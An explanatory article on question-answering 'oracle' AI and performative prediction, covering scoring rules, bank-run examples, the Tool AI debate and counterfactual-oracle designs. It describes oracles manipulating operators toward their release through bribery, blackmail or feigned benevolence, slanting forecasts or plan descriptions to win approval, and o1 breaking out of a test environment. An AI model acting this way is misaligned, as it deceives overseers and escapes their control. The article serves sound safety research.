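# Question-answering AI that ignores the consequences of its own answers

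## How an answer can change what it describes

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. A person reads the answer and decides what to do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

People act on what they read, so an answer can change the thing it describes. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank becomes more likely to fail. A system that considers such effects when choosing its answers is acting on the world, even if it can only print text. Researchers have proposed a series of designs meant to give useful answers without acting on the world in this way, from Tool AI in 2012 to the research organisation LawZero's Scientist AI in 2025 and 2026.

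Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who make the formal safety case for Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to use such a system for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work generally. They also want it to check other AI systems, which a system with its own stake in what happens next would do poorly. When an AI agent proposes an action, the question-answering system estimates the probability that the action does harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

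### Terms

An agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects it expects them to have. It doesn't need a robot arm or a bank account, so a system that can only print text is an agent if it picks its sentences for their effects. A predictor outputs probabilities or expected values for statements about the world, such as a 0.3 probability that a particular bank will fail by June. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can be either a pure predictor or an agent with a very narrow channel to the outside, because the description limits the system's outputs but doesn't specify how it chooses them.

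The usual tool for rewarding a predictor is a proper scoring rule: a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is the simplest case. A forecaster who announces probability p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

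q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is; it peaks at 0.25 when q is one half and is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. As long as q doesn't change, the forecaster can reduce the expected penalty only through (p − q)², which is zero when they report q. Somebody who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Such rules are very widely used. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the logarithmic scoring rule, with its sign flipped, is the loss used to train current language models.

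All of this leans on the proviso. Once the forecast moves q, the forecaster has a grip on the unpredictability term as well.

### Forecasts that move their targets

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority would cause activity that made the forecast wrong. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history and adds present-day cases. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it shows the clip prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it.

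The current name for this problem comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought it into machine learning. A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance of the event predicted. The paper's opening example is a bank that rates a loan applicant as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. This is a fair warning about predictions that people read, but it is too strong if taken literally, since a forecast can concern people without anyone seeing it.

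This influence is not bad in itself. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of disease in order to prevent the disease. Drivers want a collision alarm to help them avoid the crash it predicts, even though avoiding the crash makes the prediction false.

### A bank that may fail

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.5 if nobody publishes a forecast, and with probability 0.3 + 0.5p if a newspaper publishes the forecast p. The numbers are invented, but gloomier forecasts do commonly frighten more depositors. A published forecast of 0.4 leaves the probability at 0.5, the same as publishing nothing. What probability should a forecasting system publish?

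One candidate forecast is 0.5, which would be correct if nobody read it. But printing it raises the chance of failure to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the forecast is too low by five percentage points.

The obvious repair is to print 0.55 instead. That moves the chance to 0.575. Printing 0.575 moves it to 0.5875, and so on, with the gap to 0.6 halving at every step. To get there directly, look for a forecast equal to the chance it produces:

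p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.3, so p = 0.6.

If the AI publishes a 0.6 probability that the bank will fail, the bank does fail with probability 0.6. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a self-consistent prediction, or a fixed point.

Now take a forecaster that minimises its expected squared error and knows how its forecast affects depositors. Multiplied out, the expected penalty is p² − 2qp + q. With q = 0.3 + 0.5p this becomes

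p² − 0.6p − p² + 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The squared terms cancel, and the remaining penalty falls in a straight line as p rises. The penalty is therefore lowest at the highest possible forecast, so the system announces 1.0, certain failure. The true chance of failure is then 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Part of penalty from being wrong | Part from unpredictability | Expected penalty |
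|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The false forecast beats the true one because a bank with an 80% chance of failing is easier to call than one with a 60% chance. Going from 0.6 to 1.0 costs the forecaster 0.04 in error and saves it 0.08 in unpredictability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to a good score learning and steering, and the bank shows how far they can pull apart. If the chance of failure were stuck at 0.6 whatever the paper printed, announcing 1.0 would cost 0.40 instead of 0.24, and no score-minimising forecaster would do it. (The problem is not peculiar to squared error: Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast is not the self-consistent one.)

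The 0.5 is a baseline, useful to a regulator who wants to know how the bank stands before anyone comments publicly, or to an editor deciding whether to publish a forecast at all. A designer can obtain it by hiding the answer on randomly chosen occasions and scoring only the hidden answers. It misleads a depositor who reads it in the newspaper, slightly in this example but badly in cases where readers react more strongly.

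Anyone who has to act after publication, such as a creditor, can rely on the 0.6 forecast, because over many such banks six in ten will fail. But publishing the forecast raised the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.6. Self-consistency is a standard of accuracy, so a forecast can meet it and still leave the bank worse off than if nothing had been published.

The forecast of 1.0 gets the best score, but readers can't correct for its exaggeration because it has lost most of the information about how shaky the bank is. If the 0.3 in the formula were any other number between 0.25 and 0.5, the best-scoring forecast would still be 1.0, so somewhat shaky banks and very shaky ones get the same forecast.

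Even a system built to save the bank would give a false forecast. It would print 0, which would lower the chance of failure to 0.3, so the forecast would be off by thirty percentage points. Printing 0 would also stop working once depositors noticed that the paper did so for every bank.

### No self-consistent forecast, or too many

The bank example has exactly one self-consistent forecast because of how readers respond to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a single probability, the proof can be drawn as a graph in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. The response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal from bottom left to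 top right, where the forecast equals the chance. If the chance always moves by at most some fixed fraction of the change in the forecast, as with the bank's one half, the lines meet only once.

The 1954 result assumes continuity, which does not always hold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think social life violates continuity so often that the result rarely applies. Suppose the government rescues a bank whenever the published forecast of its probability of failure is above 0.5, and that a rescued bank fails with probability 0.1 and an unrescued one with probability 0.8. A forecast of 0.5 or less then leads to a probability of 0.8, and a higher forecast leads to 0.1, so no forecast can match the probability it produces.

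Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. He proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find randomised forecasts that stay calibrated after publication, however abruptly people respond. In the rescue case, the forecaster could publish 0.5 four times in seven and slightly above 0.5 the other three times. Banks would then fail about half the time overall, which matches the forecasts on average. But the forecasts would be useless to a depositor, whose bank has either a 0.8 or a 0.1 chance of failing. Perdomo makes the same point more generally, noting that a forecast can pass demanding tests of calibration and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Calibration is therefore a fairly weak requirement when the forecaster influences the result.

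The case with several self-consistent forecasts is more awkward for oracle design. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example with a curved response, in which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct if published. Squared error scores the bank's probable survival and its probable ruin the same, because the expected penalty at a self-consistent forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. Repeated correction doesn't select the better outcome either, because the result depends on the starting forecast. A forecaster that keeps updating to the chance it has just produced moves down to 0.1 if it starts slightly below 0.6, and up to 0.9 if it starts slightly above.

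When more than one forecast would come true if announced, something has to determine which one the oracle gives. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle whose forecast of rising share prices makes them rise, and whose forecast of falling prices makes them fall. Ideally, the oracle would give the forecast that is better for humanity, but people hoped that building an oracle would let them avoid having to specify what is better for humanity.

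### Predicting effects, choosing for them, being selected for them

People often run together three ways in which an answer's effects can enter a system.

Predicting the effects of an answer is a form of knowledge. Asked "if the newspaper prints a failure probability of 1.0, how likely is failure?", a good predictor replies 0.8. Its own influence is a fact about the world, and a system ignorant of that influence would forecast less accurately and couldn't help an editor who wants to know what publication would do. Bengio and colleagues fully accept this and intend their predictor to forecast the effects of its own released answers.

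*Choosing for effects* is what the score-minimising forecaster does when it prints 1.0. The knowledge can be exactly the same. The difference lies in what the knowledge is for, since here the forecast's effect on depositors is the reason for the forecast. Rubi and Johannes call a system consequence-blind if it does not take the effects of its answer into account when it chooses the answer. (The word invites confusion, because a consequence-blind system in this sense may still be able to describe those effects when somebody asks about them.)

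*Being selected for effects* requires no such knowledge. Suppose a hundred towns each have a bank like the one above and a crude forecasting program whose number the local paper prints. The programs contain no model of depositors, and some happen to forecast higher than others. Every year the owner scores them, deletes the worst and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the best. A program that prints 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.23, against 0.24 for one that prints the self-consistent 0.6. This advantage is tiny, but it favours higher numbers every year, so the population drifts towards 1.0. The owner's selection causes the drift, quite possibly without the owner noticing.

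*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a small experiment that produced this effect. A learner had to forecast two quantities that vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. The researchers added a lever by which a forecast above 0.5 for one quantity removed the random variation in the other at the next step, making later forecasts easier. When trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the learner to reduce the present error, the learner almost never used the lever. The researchers then trained the same learner with population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the highest-scoring fifth regularly replace the lowest-scoring fifth. With large populations, learners often began to use the lever, although the measure of success had not changed. The paper describes the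 incentive as present all along and revealed by the population-based training.

They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift further. Their remedy was to rotate learners between copies of the environment, so that the gains from pulling the lever go to whichever learner comes next. This worked well in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. It wouldn't help the hundred towns either, because there a forecast's influence improves its own score. These are toy environments with the lever built in on purpose, so the results establish the mechanism but don't estimate how often it operates in real training. They do show designers that making a learner short-sighted doesn't guarantee that the training process around it is short-sighted too.

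Designs meant to make question-answering safe try to rule out choice and selection, but not prediction. Ruling out selection means controlling how people train and pick the system, which is the purpose of LawZero's requirement that training be consequence-invariant. To rule out choice, a design has to control how the finished system arrives at an answer. A design could rule out one without ruling out the other.

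*Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay about this kind of system, distinguishes whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers from whether it cares about them as its users do, enough to warn users when something they value is at stake. The drawback of a system that gives no weight to consequences is that it has no reason to volunteer a warning, so the user has to know to ask.

### Why a narrow channel is not enough

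In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that a question-answering AI, or oracle, can't hack its way out of confinement and can influence the world only through its answers. Even then, they argue, an oracle that knows enough about people might get its operators to give it more control by feigning benevolence, by bribery or blackmail, or through answers whose effects slowly add up to its release.

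Armstrong and O'Rourke's model of this is deliberately simple. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. At least one output on the list eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward. A reward-maximising oracle therefore picks such an output, whatever the question was. This conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first is that some text could lead careful operators to release the oracle. Nobody knows whether this is true, but Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst because a design that is safe in that case should also be safe in milder ones. The second is that the reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. The designer controls this, so it is the more promising assumption to change.

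An oracle with no goal of being released may still cause trouble if it is rewarded for accuracy, because some worlds are easier to predict than others. That is why 1.0 beat 0.6 in the bank example. Rubi and Johannes argue that because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence. This is speculation about systems with far more influence than a bank forecast in a local paper. But the incentive has the same form in both cases, and the forecaster has more to gain as more people rely on its answers.

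An AI can cause some harms without any incentive to do so. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists simple dependence on the oracle as a danger, along with traps and social engineering. In the bank example, the newspaper sincerely reported a 50% chance of failure, and publishing that forecast raised the chance to 55%.

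## Tool AI and the dispute over whether answering needs agency

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is dangerous because it maximises a reward. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why a question-answering system should maximise anything. He raised this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent, and that even the literature on oracles described an agent locked in a box.

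His alternative was "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky compared an agent with a tool. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. The tool's instructions don't include maximising P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the scoring. He thought the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all existing software could run this way.

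He anticipated three objections. If AI has to improve itself to become powerful, he argued, a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. If the system needs more data, it can print a proposal for collecting it. And if some programmers build agents anyway to gain power, they are already ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory. The remedy in that case, he argued, is security against them.

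### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the same year. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, starts from a sketch of a program that Karnofsky himself had written out in an earlier conversation:

1. Work out from the user's request what counts as a good outcome.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action.
3. Score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
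4. Report that action.

This program ranks all the plans by their predicted consequences before it reports anything. It differs from an agent's program only in lacking the last line, which executes a plan.

No real program could run through every action, either. Researchers took about fifteen years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in 20, even though a computer can calculate exactly what any single move does. A system that plans in the open world has to take shortcuts, so the plan it prints depends partly on the request and partly on which plans its search happens to find. To beat people at such problems, it would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which route-finding software doesn't have to do. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from 2014, gives the awkward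 case of somebody asking for the best plan that their money, energy and influence allow. The AI is itself one of their resources, perhaps the most powerful one, so the best plan may be to set the AI to work.

Someone then has to read the plan, which may be too complex to check. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a search tree of billions of move sequences. A planning system might print a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify by hand that the protein folds as predicted. If the program must produce plans that people can understand, it has to predict how readers will react to different explanations and choose between them on that basis.

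Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter to show what can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program scored on the accuracy of the reader's beliefs can do well with a self-fulfilling answer like this. Scoring it on how good the outcome is would reward a useful falsehood, and scoring it on the reader's happiness would reward talking the reader into taking drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of these failures is certain.

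Even a truthful report must omit some of a plan's consequences, because there are more than a person could read. Suppose a plan for freeing computer storage works by overwriting everyone's music. Unless the program takes into account that people value music, nothing would lead it to report the loss. This is the hardest of Yudkowsky's points to answer, since a fixed display routine only moves the choice to the programmer, who must decide in advance which effects to show.

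Karnofsky proposed just such fixed routines in the comments under the reply. He pointed out that nobody could read the internal calculations of Google Maps either, and yet its display tells drivers what they need. Yudkowsky thought route maps far too simple to support the comparison. But he granted that it was "not unthinkable" to build a superhuman planner whose output people could read and which did no reasoning about what readers understand. He expected it to be hard. So by the end the two men were disagreeing about difficulty, where the original posts had seemed to disagree about what is possible. (Much of the rest of the reply defends the institute: its skills would be needed for tools too, and few other AI researchers had thought of tool AI as the obvious answer.)

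### Choosing a plan and choosing a message

The disease example works only if the program chooses its words for their effect on the patient. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* replies that a tool would keep finding an answer separate from presenting it. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows where that separation has to occur.

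Arbital describes an agent as a loop. The agent observes the world, builds a model, forecasts the effects of possible policies, chooses one by its expected consequences, and carries it out. Limiting the system to text changes only the last step. A planning oracle in Arbital's sense differs at the point of choice. It selects the plan that would have the best consequences if people carried it out, and it ignores the chance that they won't. With U for the value of the outcome, the two systems maximise different quantities:

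- an agent: the expected value of U, given that it prints the plan;
- a planning oracle: the expected value of U, given that it prints the plan and people carry it out.

Suppose a regulator asks how to save a bank that otherwise has a 0.5 chance of survival. A merger would raise the chance to 0.9, but the regulator dislikes mergers and would agree with probability 0.2. An emergency loan would raise it to 0.7, and the regulator would agree with probability 0.9. The planning oracle compares 0.9 with 0.7 and prints the merger. The agent allows for refusal:

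merger: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

loan: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68

The agent therefore prints the loan. If a misleading description of the merger would raise the chance of agreement to 0.95, the expected chance of survival becomes 0.88, so the agent prints that description instead. Misleading people would not raise the planning oracle's score, because that score already assumes agreement.

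*Superintelligence 16*, a 2014 post for a reading group, makes the same distinction but cautions that the plan may fulfil the request in a perverse way that the reader doesn't notice, though at least nothing has selected the plan for hiding the flaw. In *Tools versus agents*, a tool asked how to prevent human suffering proposes either curing all diseases or killing everybody. Any reader would notice what is wrong with the second plan, but could miss a similar flaw on page 900 of an industrial plan.

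### Bostrom on oracles and tools

The reading group was reading a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*. He calls a system a tool if nobody designed it to pursue goals, so some oracles are tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, the group's summary of his treatment of oracles, even an oracle with the wrong goals might be useful under tight confinement, but one that works perfectly would still give great power to whoever runs it. Bostrom also thinks people could use any of these types of AI to build the others, so the types don't differ in what they can ultimately do.

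Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, has a worry about tools close to Yudkowsky's, that a strong enough search for solutions behaves much like a goal. He therefore suggests, contrary to Karnofsky, that giving a superintelligence an openly agent-like structure can make it more predictable and transparent, because if a system is going to plan anyway, people are better off knowing where the planning happens.

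*Superintelligence 16* questions the premise that a powerful tool must search for plans. One could build a program that takes a user's intended action as input and describes the main consequences. *Superintelligence 16* grants that this program also picks an unusually apt output from a vast number of possible ones, but the program picks it for its accuracy as a description, not for its effect on the world.

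### A system that only estimates probabilities

A designer could simplify such a program further, into a pure predictor. The regulator asks how likely the bank is to survive if it merges, and the predictor gives the answer 0.9. Much of Yudkowsky's reply no longer applies, because the regulator thought of the merger, so the predictor hasn't ranked any plans, and a single number leaves little room for slanted explanation.

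A predictor can still leave out an important consequence, because the regulator has to think to ask whether the merger would close half the branches. Unlike a planner, it can only assess what people or other programs give it, so it can't suggest something its user never considered.

The disease example applies to a predictor only if something selects its numbers based on what happens after people read them. Scoring a system on its published forecasts does this, which is why a forecast of 1.0 scored better than 0.6 in the bank example.

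Arbital raises a different difficulty. A program with limited computing time has to decide what to calculate next, and if it can't choose its thoughts based on their expected results, it might think very badly. Arbital calls this outcome "safe but useless". In an older passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that even a pure question-answerer needs goals, because it has to plan how to gather knowledge and pick the answer out of all possible responses.

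That is true in the sense that a predictor can choose calculations because they sharpen an estimate, but it need not choose the estimate for its effect on readers. Similarly, a chess program that spends longer on complicated positions chooses its calculations for their results without trying to affect its opponent's state of mind. The danger begins when a predictor is also allowed to sharpen its estimates by means other than calculation, such as acquiring more computers or making the world easier to forecast. Arbital adds that designers may not know how far the means extend, because enough optimisation could produce a system that plans internally even though nobody wrote a planner into it. These arguments don't show how likely that is for a system trained only to predict.

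### Whether tools can compete

A safe tool would do little good if everybody preferred agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer them, because agents are more useful and become more intelligent.

The argument from usefulness is that people want results rather than instructions, and that requiring a person to approve every step slows the system down. If human review accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole more than twice as fast, and as the software gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later players mainly picked between the programs' suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, people were increasingly losing games through their own errors, some as trivial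 as clicking on the wrong square. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* describes the same progression in everyday office automation, where people write a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

Gwern also argues that agents can learn from less data than tools because they choose what to try. Suppose a machine breaks above some unknown load between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and a learner has to find the limit to within a kilogram. It would need roughly a thousand trials at random loads. If it picks the loads itself, it can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten trials are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a theoretical result for a toy problem in which an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random trials but only log(1/ε) chosen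 ones. He also points to the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Finally, he offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool because it can decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Gwern's notion of agency is very broad, though. It covers a neural network that gives more weight to some parts of its input, and a training program that selects which stored examples to train on next. Neither chooses an answer based on what readers will do with it, so a predictor that ignores the consequences of its answers could use both. Loading machines until they break is a different kind of choice, because it changes the world outside the computer. AlphaGo's practice games didn't change the outside world, but they depended on an exact simulation of Go,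 and nobody has an exact simulation of a banking system.

The commercial half of his forecast has held up well. In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs programs. Both companies were still building and selling agents in 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both critics of the laboratories, attributes this to business sense and to what users want. It also claims that AI systems become more agent-like as training makes them more effective, whether or not engineers intend it, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But OpenAI had trained o1 with rewards for solving problems, so the case is weak evidence about a system trained only for accurate prediction.

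Karnofsky's default picture has therefore done badly as a forecast of what companies would sell. The evidence on how models learn is more mixed. Language models gained much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to his picture than to Gwern's, although developers now add a good deal of training by reward. Gwern answers that agents wrote the text, and that a model trained only to predict it, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, already imitates them well.

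The success of agents also creates a use for non-agents. Arbital asks how a question-answering AI would help against harm done by somebody else's agent, and one reply is that it could check what agents propose to do, as LawZero intends for Scientist AI. Gwern's argument about delay is weaker here, because it applies to slow human reviewers and a predictor can run at machine speed. His argument about learning is stronger, because a predictor that understands the world less well than the agent it is checking may underestimate the risk of a harmful action and let it through. Checking a proposed action is often easier than finding it, but developers would still have to accept a check that costs money and sometimes blocks actions their customers want.

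## Two oracle designs: unread answers and short lists of answers

The forecaster in the bank example exaggerates because its score depends on what happens after depositors read the forecast. In a 2017 paper on oracles, revised in 2018, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that deal with this. Their counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Their low-bandwidth oracle can earn a score from answers that people read, but it must pick each one from a short list drawn up beforehand. For both designs, they keep their model's pessimistic assumptions that the oracle maximises its reward and that some text could persuade its operators to release it.

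### The counterfactual oracle

The procedure has four steps.

1. A user submits a question, and the oracle writes its answer to a sealed store.
2. A random device, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether to hide the answer. It might do so one time in ten.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its run ends. Only then does the user read the answer.
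4. If the device does hide the answer, nobody reads it. A machine waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays out the reward.

The fourth step is the erasure event. (The name is slightly misleading, since the machine has to keep a copy to score.)

Write E for the erasure event and I for an indicator that equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the oracle's forecast of some quantity y, and let the score be minus the squared error. The reward is then

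R = I × −(p − y)².

When there is no erasure, I is zero and so is the reward, whatever the forecast was. The expected reward therefore comes entirely from erasures:

expected R = −P(E) × (expected value of (p − y)², given E).

The random device ignores the forecast, so P(E) is a constant. And if nobody reads the forecast, the forecast can't change y. Let m be the average value of y when nobody reads the forecast, and v its variance. Then

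expected R = −P(E) × [(p − m)² + v].

This is the same split into error and unpredictability as in the bank example, but now the forecaster can't affect the unpredictability term v. It can raise the expected reward only by bringing p closer to m, so its best answer is the expected value given that nobody reads the answer. For the bank, that is 0.5. The best answer doesn't depend on how rare erasures are, because P(E) multiplies the whole expression.

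The argument also covers answers far worse than an exaggerated forecast, such as a message that talks the operators into releasing the oracle. The message works only if they read it, and whenever they read it the reward is already fixed at zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram. The diagram contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and the reward is attached to the second. The answer still affects the first world, but no path of arrows leads from there to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. This holds only if the diagram is right, and any leak of the hidden answer into the unread world would add an arrow that the diagram leaves out.

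### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that had to forecast their profits. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read a forecast p, the company makes

0.7 × (26 − i) + 0.6p,

as might happen if an optimistic forecast attracted investors.

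Company 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast. Only erased forecasts count towards the score, so the oracle's best forecast is 6. If people read that forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low for anyone who acts on it. A self-consistent forecast, which allows for its own publication, solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. This is higher than 7.8 because a higher forecast also raises the profit.

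Under this rule, every company ends up making 1.3 times its published forecast, so the forecasts still rank the companies correctly. That is enough for an investor who only wants to know which company will do best, and one who needs the amount could privately multiply the forecast by 1.3. But nobody knows the multiplier for a real company, and real investors might put so much money into the top few companies that the ranking changes too.

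### What the user gives up

A machine has to score the hidden answers without help from anyone who has seen them. It can look up next June's copper price and subtract the oracle's prediction, but it can't carry on a conversation in which the user asks for an explanation and then asks what the explanation meant. The oracle can handle questions of judgement indirectly if a panel agrees to write its own verdict next June without having seen the oracle's answer, and the oracle predicts that verdict. The panel then has to reach a verdict every time an erasure occurs.

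The answer also describes a world in which nobody reads it, so a forecast of 0.5 misleads the bank's depositors, who do read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. The objection doesn't apply to questions about tomorrow's weather, because forecasts don't affect the weather.

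When people want a warning, they usually want to know what would happen if no one read the answer, as with the collision alarm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks. Suppose faulty wiring will burn down a factory in March, and the owner would repair it if warned. The counterfactual oracle forecasts a fire, the owner calls an electrician, and there is no fire. No self-consistent forecast exists in this case, as with the bank that the government might rescue.

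The 2021 work also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the system's planning, which uses a model of a world where nobody reads the answer. Users then get every real answer, but accuracy depends on the model, because there are no real unread cases to correct it.

In the original design, some users get no answer, and they can't ask again. If they could repeat the question until an answer got through, people would read an answer in every case, including the cases that the machine scores. Company 20 would then make 4.2 + 0.6p even after an erasure, and an oracle that gave the same answer each time would be accurate only at 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the design was supposed to avoid. The design therefore needs the ban on asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would keep to it, because operators would want answers to all their questions and could easily rephrase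 one, or split it into parts, without meaning to cheat.

One suggested fix is to have the oracle assume that all its later answers will also go unread. Armstrong replied that this describes a very unlikely world full of frustrated users, and that the oracle would base all its answers on how people behave there. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being erased, the chance of six erasures in a row is one in a million. He thought it better to cut down on repeated questions.

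The erasure rate is a compromise, because each erased answer is scored for training but leaves a user without a reply. Erasing one answer in ten yields about a hundred scored answers per thousand questions, while erasing one in a hundred yields about ten. Rubi and Johannes expect this kind of training to be slow and expensive.

### Erasure as a form of training

Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether a plain sequence predictor could do the job of a reward-maximising oracle. Armstrong (2019) answers that it can in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. The predictor works from a record of observations and its own earlier predictions, with a special marker added whenever an erasure happens. To answer a question, it forecasts the next observation as if the marker had just appeared, whether or not it will.

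Operators can compare the forecast made with the marker to the forecast made without it. For company 20, these are about 6 and 10.5 if people read nearly all the answers. Armstrong takes the gap as a sign of how far a prediction could manipulate its readers. But the gap measures influence of any kind, so the factory owner's fire warning would also show a large one.

Wei Dai (2019) restated the idea in ordinary machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. When an erasure occurs, the question becomes a training example. Somebody produces the correct answer, called the label, without any influence from the oracle. A simple program measures the distance between the label and the oracle's output, and the learner adjusts. On all other occasions, people read the output and the learner doesn't change. Skipping the update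 also fixes a problem with the original design, which gives a reward of zero for every answer that people read. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, a learner that trains on those zeros gets 99 rewards that have nothing to do with the quality of its answers.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains the advantage of choosing training examples at random, and only after the system has answered, over the usual routine of collecting labelled examples, training a system and then putting it to use. In the usual routine, the world may change until the examples no longer represent it, and the system may learn accidental patterns in them. If a random device instead picks the examples from the questions that users are asking, and the learner can't tell which it will pick, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on the training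 cases implies good behaviour on the others. Christiano thinks this is overkill in most cases, and values it mainly as evidence that a robust method with fairly low overhead exists if people ever need one.

However, the guarantee concerns only typical behaviour. Suppose a system gives one disastrous answer in ten thousand, and erasures hide one answer in a hundred. A person then has a 99% chance of reading the first disastrous answer.

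### Training on questions already resolved

A much easier way to get outcomes that the oracle didn't influence is to use old ones. A model trained this year on the bank failures of 2019 can't have caused them by frightening depositors. Each resolved question serves the same purpose as an erasure, but no user has to go without an answer. In 2025 and 2026, research groups that trained language models to forecast commonly used this method. They took closed questions from prediction markets or wrote questions from old news reports, kept later information away from the model, and rewarded it for accuracy.

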